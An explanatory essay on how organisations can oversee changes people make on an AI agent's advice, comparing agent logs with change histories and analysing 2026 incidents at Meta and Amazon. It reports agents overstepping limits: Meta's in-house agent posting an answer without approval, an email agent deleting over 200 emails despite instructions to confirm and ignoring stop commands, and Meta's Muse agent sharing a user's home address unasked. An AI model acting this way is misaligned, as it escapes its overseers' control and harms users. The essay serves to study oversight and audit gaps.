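# Overseeing what people do with an AI agent's advice

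## AI agents, their logs and the people who use their answers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools, such as search, code execution or posting messages. The agent's software keeps a log of what the agent read, wrote and did, which the organisation running the agent can use to check its work. Often, the agent's last step is to give an answer to a person, who then changes something in another system under their own name, such as a firewall rule or a patient's prescription. The agent's log ends with the answer and doesn't record that change. To oversee what people do with an agent's advice, an organisation has to find those changes, connect them with the advice that prompted them, and decide whose job it is to check.

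Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts any AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, from running code to sending messages to other agents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* distinguishes agents from chatbots by the way they work, in a repeated loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. Neither definition requires the agent to alter anything of consequence. An agent whose tools only search and read still works in this loop, and it ends by producing a recommendation, meaning any output that a person may act on, whether an answer, a plan, a score, a draft or a command to run.

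AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in customers' software systems. According to AWS's security documentation, the agent's tools could open tickets and support cases but could not otherwise alter a customer's resources, so an engineer had to read the diagnosis and make the repair. On 25 August 2026, AWS announced in *What's new* that customers could now let the agent create or modify resources on request, an option that is off by default. The same repair can therefore be a direct effect of the agent, if the agent makes it through a tool, or a human-mediated effect, if an engineer makes it because of the agent's recommendation. If an engineer doesn't make a needed repair because the agent reported that all was well, that is also a human-mediated effect.

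### Oversight and the records it needs

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override the behaviour of an automated system. One such mechanism is an approval step, which blocks a change until a named person authorises it.

Oversight after the event depends on records, and an agent's advice usually involves at least two. The agent's own software keeps an agent-level log of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and permission checks. The system of record, such as an access-control service, a patient record or a loan file, holds the consequential change and normally has its own change history. An audit trail must meet a stricter standard than either. It is a time-ordered, tamper-evident record from which a reviewer can reconstruct who did what, when and on what basis.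 A change history may show who did what and when, but not on what basis.

Responsibility for all this falls on the provider, the organisation that supplies the AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work. For example, AWS is the provider of its DevOps agent, and a retailer whose engineers use the agent to keep a website running is a deployer. The engineers who act on the agent's advice work for the retailer, and AWS may never learn what they did.

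### What the two logs contain

Agent logs can be very detailed. AWS describes a journal that holds every reasoning step and action of its agent, and the agent cannot modify existing entries. CloudTrail, a separate AWS service, records calls to the agent, including what the request was, who made it, when, and from which network address. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports its own activity, has also published conventions for agents, and vendors of monitoring tools build on them. One vendor, Honeycomb, lists eight operation names for agent activity, including `invoke_agent` for the start of a run, `retrieval` for fetching documents, `execute_tool` for a tool call and `chat` for a call to the model. All eight describe what the software does, and none is for recording that a person read the answer and acted on it.

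The following log uses those names, but the company, the people and every entry are invented. An engineer asks the company's internal agent why a group of new contractors cannot open a sales dashboard.

Agent-level log (invented)

| run_id | step | operation | content | outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-7f31 | 1 | invoke_agent | Request from chat user U-2093: why can the new contractors not open the sales dashboard? | accepted |
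| r-7f31 | 2 | retrieval | Help page KB-118, "Dashboard access" | one page returned |
| r-7f31 | 3 | permission_check | Read access to the staff directory | allowed |
| r-7f31 | 4 | execute_tool | Look up the groups that the contractors belong to | "analytics-readers" missing |
| r-7f31 | 5 | chat | Answer: add the contractors to "analytics-readers" | delivered |

The engineer reads the answer, opens the company's access-control service and adds the contractors to the group. The service makes this entry.

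Access-control log (invented)

| change_no | changed_at | administrator | object | before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55902 | 12 May 2026, 14:26 | Dana Whitlock | group 3318 | 41 members | 81 members |

A reviewer would have to look outside the logs to learn that group 3318 is "analytics-readers" and that Dana Whitlock is chat user U-2093. The two logs have no field in common, so neither the run number nor the change number can be used to match their entries. Most real logs would include clock times, so a reviewer might notice two entries a few minutes apart and guess that one led to the other, but the guess could be wrong because Whitlock could have asked a colleague in the meantime.

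Suppose the help page is two years old, and "analytics-readers" has since gained access to the payroll tables. Forty contractors can now read everyone's salary. A reviewer of the agent's log would find a permitted lookup and a delivered answer, and a reviewer of the access-control log would find an administrator making a change she was authorized to make. Both logs are accurate, and neither shows that she relied on the agent's outdated answer, which was the mistake. This example is invented, but engineers followed an agent's advice in real incidents at Meta and at Amazon.

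The record would look different if the agent had asked permission and then made the change itself. According to AWS's *ApprovalAction* reference page, an approval in the AWS product includes the identifier of the paused tool call that requested it, so a reviewer can trace the person's decision to the agent's action and back. Whitlock's entry has no place for such an identifier.

### Why oversight has centred on what agents do

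Researchers studied how people over-rely on machine advice long before there were AI agents of this kind. Agents seemed new because they act. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) make this distinction in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, contrasting earlier findings that people may accept a recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it with an agent's ability to edit files, submit a form or change a booking. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* introduce the idea in the same way, with a model that emails a colleague or completes a financial transaction for its user. Unwatched actions like these are an obvious concern, but they are also convenient to monitor, because each tool call passes through software that the provider or the deployer controls and can use to log or block it.

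Published descriptions of agents cover tools and monitoring more often than ways to check, undo or challenge what an agent does. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks, and coded what each showed about how an agent is controlled. The tools the agent uses to act were clearly visible in 40 documents, and monitoring or traces of its activity in 37. Only 6 made clear where a check comes before a consequential action, 2 explained how anyone could undo the damage, and 1 explained how an affected person could challenge the result. The counts rest mainly on one coder's judgement and on a sample chosen for its detail, and a company may have controls that it does not publish. They are still a fair guide to what people writing about agents have concentrated on.

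Even the remedy Shi and DiFranzo propose starts from an agent's action. In it, a reviewer follows each consequential act through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. "Action" here means the tool call or sequence of tool calls that changes something's state. Whitlock's agent made no such call, so a reviewer applying the method to its log would have nothing to follow.

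The people who oversee agents day to day also focus on the agent's own work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and found four forms of oversight. Developers set limits before giving the agent a task, worked out a plan with it, watched it while it ran and reviewed what it had produced. This focus is reasonable for a coding agent, since the code is what matters and the agent wrote it, but it is poorly suited to an agent that only explains which setting to change.

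Mitchell and colleagues also criticise the design of agents, arguing that they present their processing on their own terms, when effective oversight would start from what a person needs in order to understand and stay attentive. Parts of their summary of what the European Union's AI Act expects of human overseers apply to advice: an overseer should be able to disregard an output, and should stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A person needs these abilities while reading the answer, but they don't provide a record of what the person did next.

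### Why advice still matters when agents can act

The best evidence on how organisations run agents suggests that people still carried out or checked much of the agents' work, at least in 2025. Human-mediated effects may therefore be more than a passing problem. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November of that year. One team built an agent for site reliability (keeping online services running) that recommends fixes for engineers to carry out. Another team's agent has read-only access to the live system and writes bug reports for engineers to review. Agents that serve outside customers also tended to assist a human expert, who checked the output last.

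The survey figures are consistent with this picture but do not prove it, and they are weaker evidence than the two case studies. About 52% of the systems mainly served the organisation's own employees, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. An intervention may be a click on an approval button or a repair by hand, so the second figure does not show how often people make the change themselves. Pan and colleagues also recruited their sample largely through their professional networks, and they warn against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

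The teams had good reasons to withhold write access. Without it, an agent cannot damage a live system directly, even if its diagnosis is wrong or an attacker has planted instructions in the material it reads. An engineer has to make the change and may notice the error first. But the change is then recorded in another system, under the engineer's name, rather than in the agent's log. The agent's log will be full of harmless lookups and will look much the same whether the advice was good or bad.

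Reassuring statistics about agents can leave out what people do on an agent's advice. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies build on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Because these figures cover only tool calls, if an agent looks up a database's settings and a person then deletes the database on its advice, the lookup is counted as a reversible action and the deletion is not counted. Anthropic acknowledges that it has a limited view as a provider. Human review may happen where Anthropic can't see it, and the company could not determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered were ever executed.

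The company again used Claude to classify a sample of 500,000 occasions on which users interrupted Claude Code, its coding agent. In 7% of them, the user had received enough help to carry on alone. In another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. Both shares are small, but they cover only interruptions, so they exclude users who wait for the agent to finish and then deploy the result by hand.

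An agent that has the power to act still gives advice. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the new AWS feature within days of its release. In one trial, the agent diagnosed a connection failure and proposed restoring a missing firewall rule. When Takayama told it to go ahead, the software blocked the step because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions, so only a person could make the change. In another trial, the agent proposed adding a network route and did so after Takayama pressed the approval button.

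AWS has also ruled out some operations altogether. Takayama reports from the company's guide that the agent will not delete resources such as storage buckets or database tables, even if the customer's settings permit it and an operator approves. AWS wants operators to delete these themselves, with their own credentials. The agent declines, explains why and, where possible, gives guidance on how to delete the resource manually. It can therefore only advise on deletions, which are among the hardest changes to undo.

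## Two incidents in which engineers followed an agent's advice

In March 2026, Meta and Amazon each confirmed an incident in which an engineer had followed inaccurate advice from an AI system. At Meta, company and user data became visible to staff without permission to see it. At Amazon, the advice played a part in an outage of the retail website or app. Neither company has published its incident report, so outsiders depend on brief company statements and on journalists who saw internal documents. These accounts differ on how much the AI system contributed to each incident.

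### What happened at Meta

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the incident, based on internal messages and an incident report. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent was similar to OpenClaw, an agent that people can connect to their email and other accounts. After the analysis, the in-house agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

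The employee who had asked the question then acted on the advice, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). This gave engineers access to internal data about employees and users that they weren't supposed to see. Most accounts say the exposure lasted almost two hours, though ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says "over two hours". Meta classified the incident as Sev 1, the second-highest level on its internal scale. A spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled", and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

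At Meta, one engineer ran the agent and a different employee followed its advice. In the invented dashboard example, Whitlock did both, so a reviewer who knew her chat account could have searched the access-control log for her name. That method would have led a reviewer at Meta to the wrong person, because the agent's log would identify the engineer who requested the analysis.

*Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) gives a simpler account, in which an engineer queried the agent directly and it proposed the steps that exposed the data. This account has no forum post or second employee. The Information's account is better supported because its reporter had seen the internal documents. The difference matters because the post is the only thing the agent is known to have done without permission.

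### The agent's post and the employee's change

The forum post was a direct effect, because the agent used a tool to publish it. The engineer had not approved the post, so The Information had good grounds for writing that the agent took action without approval. But as far as anyone has reported, the post did not expose any data by itself. The exposure began after the employee acted on the answer, so it was a human-mediated effect.

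Meta has stressed this difference. In a statement to The Verge, reported by Futurism, a Meta spokesperson said that the agent made no technical changes itself. Meta has an interest in describing the incident this way, since it moves attention from the company's software to one employee's judgement. But the description fits the order of events in The Information's report, and no other account identifies a setting that the agent changed.

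Some accounts make the agent's part sound larger. According to *Meta Grapples With Rogue AI After Massive Internal Data Leak*, the agent "bypassed human oversight" and "took unauthorized actions". It did bypass the engineer by posting unasked, but those phrases could easily lead a reader to conclude that it also broke through an access control or changed permissions. The same article attributes the exposure to a misconfiguration that resulted from the agent's advice, which agrees with Meta's version. Nik Kairinos, chief executive of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent had needed only a human who trusted its output, not privileged access, to cause a breach. He was commenting from outside Meta, but the published sequence of events supports him.

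It is hard to say how much the missing approval mattered. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer, the engineer might have noticed the error, or might have found the answer convincing and posted it. A colleague might also have given the same bad advice without any AI. Requiring approval for the post would have given one more person the chance to catch the mistake, but it would not have checked the later change, which did the damage.

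Intelligibberish's *Meta's Rogue AI Agent Granted Engineers Access to Systems They Shouldn't See* (2026), a commentary, compares the incident with one from the month before. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had told her OpenClaw email agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted over 200 emails anyway. Stop commands from her phone didn't work, so she ran to her computer to end the process. The commentary attributes the difference between the incidents to scale and access. Another difference is that Yue's agent deleted the emails itself, so its log could show the deletions and she could limit the damage by stopping it. In the later incident, the employee acted after the agent had given its answer, so stopping the agent then would not have ended the access.

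According to Privacy Guides, an employee told The Information that other security issues, besides the agent's advice, had contributed to the incident's severity. The public accounts don't describe those issues. Meta hasn't released the question, the agent's answer or the details of the change, so outsiders can't judge whether a careful engineer would have spotted the error, or whether one person should have been able to expose so much data.

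### What happened at Amazon

After the Financial Times reported that AI-assisted changes were a factor in a series of outages at Amazon, the company published a rebuttal. In it, Amazon acknowledged that one incident involved an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that it had since addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

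Amazon did not name the tool, and it may not have been an agent in the sense used here. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, quotes the company as blaming advice from "an agent", but Amazon's post reads "an AI tool". Amazon may have changed its wording, or the quotation may be inexact. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, links one of the outages to Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant. Q may be the tool that drew on the wiki, but Amazon has not confirmed this in its post. The engineer acted on a recommendation, so the effect was human-mediated whether the tool had worked through several steps or only one.

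Amazon also did not say which outage the advice had contributed to. Its retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to the Financial Times report that Roytburg cites. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. That outage reportedly caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. On 5 March, a disruption of about six hours kept shoppers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices. Rooprai reported for Reuters that complaints on Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, peaked at about 22,000 and had fallen below 650 by 8:16 p.m. Eastern Time that day.

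Amazon has not connected the wiki advice to the six-hour outage on 5 March. It told Reuters that the outage was related to "a software code deployment", the release of new or altered code to the live site, and did not mention AI advice. Several accounts, however, make it easy to assume that the advice caused the outage. In the headline of Roytburg's article, the retail website crashes because of "inaccurate advice", and the article opens with the week's outages, including the six-hour one. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the six-hour outage and the wiki advice in the same passage without separating them.

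That explanation is not evidence of a connection, but it does not rule one out, because an engineer can write and deploy code after reading bad advice. Writers may have linked the advice to the six-hour outage because that outage is the best known of the four and the advice is the most striking detail in Amazon's statement.

### The dispute over the cause at Amazon

On 10 March, Amazon's retail technology staff met to discuss the outages. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, called the meeting mandatory, while Amazon said it was part of a routine weekly review. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, had written to staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently", according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools*.

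A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning their effects had spread widely. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the factors. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted this reference before the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, says CNBC also reported the deletion. The note also listed as a factor new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*.

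Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. The note gave a different impression, but the two statements may refer to different sets of incidents. Amazon was counting the outages its team reviewed at the meeting, which had occurred over about a week, while the note described a trend going back to the third quarter of the previous year. PC Gamer also points out that outsiders do not know which incidents the group discussed.

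A "GenAI-assisted change" could be code that an AI tool wrote, or a change that an engineer made by hand after asking a tool what to do. Amazon denied only that AI-written code was involved. An organisation that searched its records for AI-written code would miss the incident Amazon described, because a person made the change.

None of this explains why the line was deleted, and neither does Amazon's statement that the Financial Times corrected some of its first assertions. Someone may have removed the line from the draft because it was inaccurate, or to keep an embarrassing claim out of the meeting.

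Amazon also said that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI". The company said its systems had allowed a "user error" by an engineering team to have a broader impact than it should have. Yet in the same post, it mentioned the AI tool's inaccurate advice. The two statements are compatible only if Amazon meant that the cause was the weakness that let the error spread, or the engineer's decision to rely on the advice, and not the advice itself.

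Amazon's emphasis is reasonable, because limiting how far a mistake can spread protects a company whatever caused the mistake. But preventing the same mistake requires knowing why the engineer made it, and by Amazon's own account the engineer was following the tool's advice, which came from the wiki. "User error" is also too broad to be much help. Nolan reports that Amazon used the same phrase for a December outage at AWS in which engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding tool make the changes itself.

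### Which records could have shown each step

Neither company has said publicly which logs its investigators used, so the table below is inferred from the reported events. It lists the records where each step would normally appear, assuming the companies kept them.

| Incident | Step | Who took it | Record that could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Asked for an analysis of the question | Engineer | Agent-level log |
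| Meta | Posted the answer on the forum | Agent | Agent-level log and the forum's own history |
| Meta | Acted on the answer, exposing the data | Employee who had asked the question | Change history of the affected system |
| Meta | Opened the exposed data, if anyone did | Other staff | Access logs of the systems holding the data |
| Amazon | Drew advice from the old wiki page | AI tool | The tool's log and the wiki's edit history |
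| Amazon | Followed the advice | Engineer | Change or deployment history of the affected system |

Someone at Meta connected the agent's answer with the exposure, since The Information's account of the episode draws on an incident report. Meta hasn't explained how that connection was made. Investigators may have asked the employee, or the employee may have written in the forum thread that they had tried the suggestion. If so, the connection depended on the employee's memory or habits, and investigators might have missed it if the employee had been less forthcoming.

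At Amazon, an investigator could compare the wiki page's edit history with the tool's log to see whether the page was already out of date when the tool read it. That would help explain why the advice was wrong, but it would not show that the engineer had read, believed and acted on the advice.

Meta has released no log that could confirm whether the agent's actions looked normal, though some commentary treats the incident as proof that they did. Intelligibberish infers that, to the system, they were "indistinguishable from authorized human behavior". This is doubtful, because the agent's one known unapproved act was the forum post, and whether that looked normal would depend on how Meta had set the agent up. If the software let the agent post freely, the log would contain a permitted tool call. If the software required the engineer's approval, a reviewer should have been able to see that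 the approval was missing.

The inference is more plausible for the employee's change. The employee presumably had permission to make it, so the entry would have looked as ordinary as Whitlock's. To recognise the mistake, a reviewer would have needed to know who was supposed to see the data. Gidi Cohen, chief executive of the security firm Bonfy.AI, argues similarly in Knowles's article that neither the engineer nor the agent had any lasting notion of who should see the data. Cohen's company sells tools for this problem, and he bases his argument on the simpler version of events.

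Meta's assurance that nobody exploited the access also depends on records that outsiders have not seen. If the affected systems logged only some of the files opened and queries run during the two hours, Meta could not check that period in full, and the lack of evidence of misuse would be less reassuring. Knowles also reports Meta's statement that the data did not leave the company, but that concerns a different risk, since the people with improper access were Meta's own staff.

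Outsiders without access to the companies' records may turn to public databases of AI incidents, which may not distinguish what the agent did from what the person did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an incident monitor with summaries of both cases. These are marked as AI-generated and do not represent the OECD's official views. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and lists AWS among the affected services. Amazon denies both points, and the summary does not mention an engineer following advice.

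The summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* attributes the exposure to both the agent's inaccurate advice and its unapproved action, but leaves out the employee who followed the advice. A researcher who relied on these two summaries would count one failure of AI-written code, one of an agent acting alone, and no cases of a person acting on an AI system's advice.

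## What counts as an effect of an agent's advice

A change counts as a human-mediated effect if an agent produced a recommendation, a person acted or refrained from acting because of it, and something outside the agent's control is now different from what it would otherwise have been. The invented dashboard example meets all three conditions. Dana Whitlock added the contractors because of the agent's answer, and they could then read payroll data.

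Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a change happened because of the advice. If Whitlock had already decided to add the contractors when the answer arrived, the advice didn't cause the change, even though it came first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law describes how courts handle the same problem in two stages. A court first looks for a cause in fact, typically by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. It then asks about "proximate cause", which limits how far back along the causal chain responsibility reaches. The three conditions belong to the first stage, so they identify what an agent's advice changed but leave open who should answer for it.

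More than one party may be accountable for an effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates a recommendation from the decision to adopt it and from the execution of that decision, and tests each differently. A recommendation needs sound grounds, a decision needs judgement and not just reflex, and an execution must be permitted and reversible. Whitlock's change passes the test for execution because she had the authority to make it and could easily reverse it, but the agent's recommendation fails its own test because it relied on an outdated page.

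### Direct effects, approvals, misuse and ordinary mistakes

One episode can contain both direct and human-mediated effects. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived late at night, all without his knowledge. Disclosing the address was a direct effect because Muse sent it to the buyer itself. The visit was a human-mediated effect because the buyer made the trip in response to Muse's messages. The person who acts on an agent's output may therefore be a stranger to the agent's user, and may not know that an agent wrote it.

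If a person approves an agent's tool call and the software then carries it out, the effect is direct, even though a human made the final choice. Whitlock, by contrast, had no such call to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval system in which a recorder captures the agent's calls, with their details and effects, and a gate ties each approval to the details the person reviewed.

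A draft that an agent writes and a person publishes is a human-mediated effect, because the person's act puts it into force. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, study this arrangement in dataspaces, networks in which organisations exchange data under machine-readable agreements. In their design, an agent may draft an access policy, but only a human approver can release it. They prove that an agent that cannot produce an approval by itself cannot directly alter the published permissions. They note that the proof does not cover influence, so permissions may still change "as a consequence of agent actions".

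Lee and Lee made 90 single edits to a sample agreement to see how much could pass through that gap. With no filter in place, 75 of the edits changed what the agreement allowed or required. Six of those 75 only reclassified a data field, without changing the policy's wording, and an automatic comparison of the old and new policy let all six through. The test measures what an inattentive approver could release, not how often real approvers are inattentive.

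Deliberate misuse can also meet the three conditions. Suppose an employee who is about to resign wants to copy the customer list, asks an agent which export routes the security team doesn't monitor, and uses one they could not have found alone. The advice made a difference, but the employee supplied the harmful aim and the agent's answer was correct, so misuse needs separate treatment. More accurate advice might have prevented the incident at Meta, but it would only have helped this employee.

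An ordinary mistake is one a person makes without a recommendation or by departing from the one they received. If Whitlock had clicked on the wrong group, the agent's answer would explain why she had the access-control service open, but not why the wrong people gained access. Companies may call both this kind of slip and faithfully following wrong advice "user error", but correcting the source of the advice prevents a repeat only in the second case.

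### Direct and induced edges, and the missing log

In *Agents Don't Just Do Unauthorized Things*, posted on the programming site DEV Community soon after the Meta incident, Daniel Nwaneri proposes representing such effects in a graph. Its nodes are resources and permissions, and its edges are the access paths that someone has used. An overseer compares this graph with the access that the organisation meant to grant. A direct edge appears when the agent itself calls a database, opens a file or uses another service. An "induced" edge appears when the agent's output causes a person to take an action that the agent did not take. In the dashboard example, the agent's lookup in the staff directory would be a direct edge, and the contractors' new routes to the payroll tables would be induced edges.

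Nwaneri argues that the overseer can eventually drop the edge for an access path from the graph if the agent stops using it, but an induced edge stays when the agent moves on to something else. An induced edge is "effectively permanent until someone explicitly reconciles" it, meaning that a person has to find the change and reverse or accept it. He therefore suggests that organisations treat every induced change as irreversible at first, review all of them, and learn from those reviews which ones matter. He credits much of this scheme to people who commented on an earlier post, especially a user called Kalpaka.

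The claim about persistence is right for Whitlock's change, since the contractors would keep their access even if the company switched the agent off. It would also be right if the agent had added them itself through a tool, because a permission lasts until someone removes it or it expires, whoever granted it. The induced change differs because the agent's log has no entry that a reviewer could use to identify what to reverse. Nwaneri's graph mainly covers access, so it would need extending to cover a changed prescription or a refused loan.

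Dariusz Newecki, who is building a system called CORE to govern AI workers that change software, answered Nwaneri within days. In *Your Agent Has Two Logs. One of Them Doesn't Exist Yet*, he distinguishes an action log, which records what an agent executed, from a consequence log, which would record what happened as a result of its output. CORE has an action log. Its workers post their findings, proposals and outcomes to a database that nobody can edit afterwards, and when a proposal needs human approval, CORE stores the approver's identity and the time. Newecki admits that it does not store what the approver did next. If the approver also had to create a service account or widen a permission to apply the proposal, CORE would record the approval but not those steps.

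Six weeks later, in *CORE Closed Its Audit Trail*, Newecki announced that the second log now existed. He now defined it differently, as a record of why things happened: which finding led to which proposal, which approval authorised which execution, and which file changed as a result. This is an improvement for changes that CORE carries out. But the links he lists don't include changes that an approver makes by hand in another system, which was the gap he had described in his first post.

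Nwaneri and Newecki are practitioners describing their own thinking and, in Newecki's case, his own software. Neither reports testing whether these distinctions help anyone find harmful changes, and Nwaneri writes that nobody has yet implemented the graph. Their posts are useful for the vocabulary and for Newecki's frank account of the limits of his records.

### Hard cases

Here, the effect of an agent's advice means the difference between what a person chose and what they would have chosen without the advice, whether or not the choice matched the recommendation. People often follow advice only in part. In the experiment reported in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants choosing a pension portfolio received an AI recommendation that they were free to disregard, and they followed it partially and selectively. The advice changed how much risk they took and what kind, but did not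 detectably improve the return they got for that risk. No participant received advice from a person, so the experiment cannot show whether a human adviser would have had the same influence.

The definition also covers a person who uses advice to form a plan of their own. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who hears a recommended turn, infers traffic ahead and takes another route. His mathematical model of advice counts only compliance, so it omits such responses. The driver would have stayed on the original road without the advice, so the detour meets all three conditions, but a reviewer would find that the route doesn't match the recommendation. *OOM-RL II* (2026), which draws on a case of machine-suggested trades, proposes that each executed trade carry a link to a recommendation, a link to a substitution, or the label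 "manual/unlinked". That label would at least keep a reviewer from assuming that every trade followed the machine's advice.

Advice can also lead someone not to act. Suppose an agent tells a security analyst that an alert is a false alarm, the analyst closes it, and an intruder stays in the network. The network is in the same state after the analyst's decision as before. The third condition therefore compares the state with what it would otherwise have been, not with what it was earlier. This comparison needs a limit, since there are countless things a person doesn't do after reading an answer. An inaction should count only if the person would otherwise have acted, and a duty to investigate alerts is good evidence of that. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) treats causation by omission and harm through another person's later action as two separate problems in criminal law, and the analyst's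 case combines them.

When advice passes through several people, we have to decide how far to trace its effects. In another invented case, an agent tells an analyst that a supplier may have failed a safety audit. The analyst's memo says that the supplier failed, a manager reads it and tells a buyer to cancel the contract, and the buyer does. The cancellation is an effect of the agent's advice, even if the buyer has never heard of the agent. It is also an effect of the analyst's carelessness, because the agent said "may". If the manager had already decided to drop the supplier over its prices, the advice would have made no difference, and the cancellation would not be one of its effects. If the memo had led the manager to look up the audit, the advice would still have contributed, but the manager would have based the decision on their own check.

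Advice that a person asks for to justify a settled decision seems to fail the second condition. A manager who will close an office whatever the agent says does not close it because of the agent. But the manager may show the agent's analysis to a director who approves the closure because of it, and that approval is a human-mediated effect. Agreement from an agent can also stop people from reconsidering. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied 24 matches of a question-answering game in which 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents. Players failed to use correct AI help more often, at a rate of 64.5%, when an AI suggestion agreed with their own initial wrong answer. The study attributes this to confirmation bias. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues more generally that a system can shift a person's attention and confidence even when that person formally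 makes the final decision.

Finally, pieces of advice that are harmless individually may do harm in combination. Imagine that twenty teams ask the company's agent when to run their nightly backups, the agent tells each of them 2 a.m., and the shared storage fails under the load. No single team caused the failure, and an overseer who reviewed the answers one at a time would approve all twenty because each was reasonable. Nwaneri (2026), in *Your Agent Is Making Decisions Nobody Authorized*, compares this sort of problem to an investment fund whose five strategies each stayed within their limits but all leaned towards the same sector. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that reliance on common algorithmic advice can benefit each user and still leave society worse off. The definition covers such cases only if "recommendation"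 can mean a set of recommendations.

### The objection that a colleague could have said it

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, gave a short form of the main objection to treating such changes as effects of an agent. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Clayton not only denied that the agent had made any technical change but also said that a human could have posted the same bad advice, and that better knowledge or other checks by the engineer who acted on it would have avoided the incident. Spelled out in full, the argument runs:

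1. The agent supplied information and did not alter the system where the harm occurred.
2. The person knew that the advice came from a machine, could have checked it and was free to ignore it.
3. A person's free decision to act breaks the chain between an earlier influence and the harm.
4. A colleague could have given the same advice, and companies do not monitor everything colleagues tell each other.
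5. The harm is therefore user error, and the controls companies already have for user error, such as limited permissions, change reviews and training, are enough.

The opening premise is true of every effect that happens through a person's actions. Meta also had grounds for saying that the employee knew the advice came from an agent, since Clayton pointed to a disclaimer below the agent's post and to the employee's reply in the thread. And people can be good at resisting bad advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports over-reliance on misleading AI of only 1.7% among expert players, who made 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt a suggestion. But they were experts concentrating on one question at a time, and an engineer with a queue of tickets may be less careful.

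Freedom to ignore advice may also shrink with use. Oberman argues that this freedom is a property of a single exchange, while safety has to hold over a long relationship. In his model, a share ε of a person's behaviour follows the advice, and the rest is what they would have done anyway. After each exchange, the new share is (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε), where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share starts at 10%, η is 0.2 and δ is 0.05. The share rises to 27.5% after one exchange and about 41% after two, and it levels off at 80%, though no one ever forbids the person to say no. Oberman calls the equation a deliberate caricature and has no data on real users, so it illustrates how reliance could build up but is not evidence that it does.

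The premise about free decisions has some support in law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarises an English Court of Appeal decision involving fraudsters as confirming that a third party's voluntary act will normally break the chain of causation. But *Novus actus* (2023), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, adds that to break the chain, the later act must not be reasonably foreseeable. A company that gives its engineers an agent to answer technical questions can foresee that they will follow the answers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that in the SCHUFA case, which concerned a German credit-scoring company, the score itself counted as the decision because the lender simply adopted it. These rules determine who is liable but don't address how to prevent a repeat.

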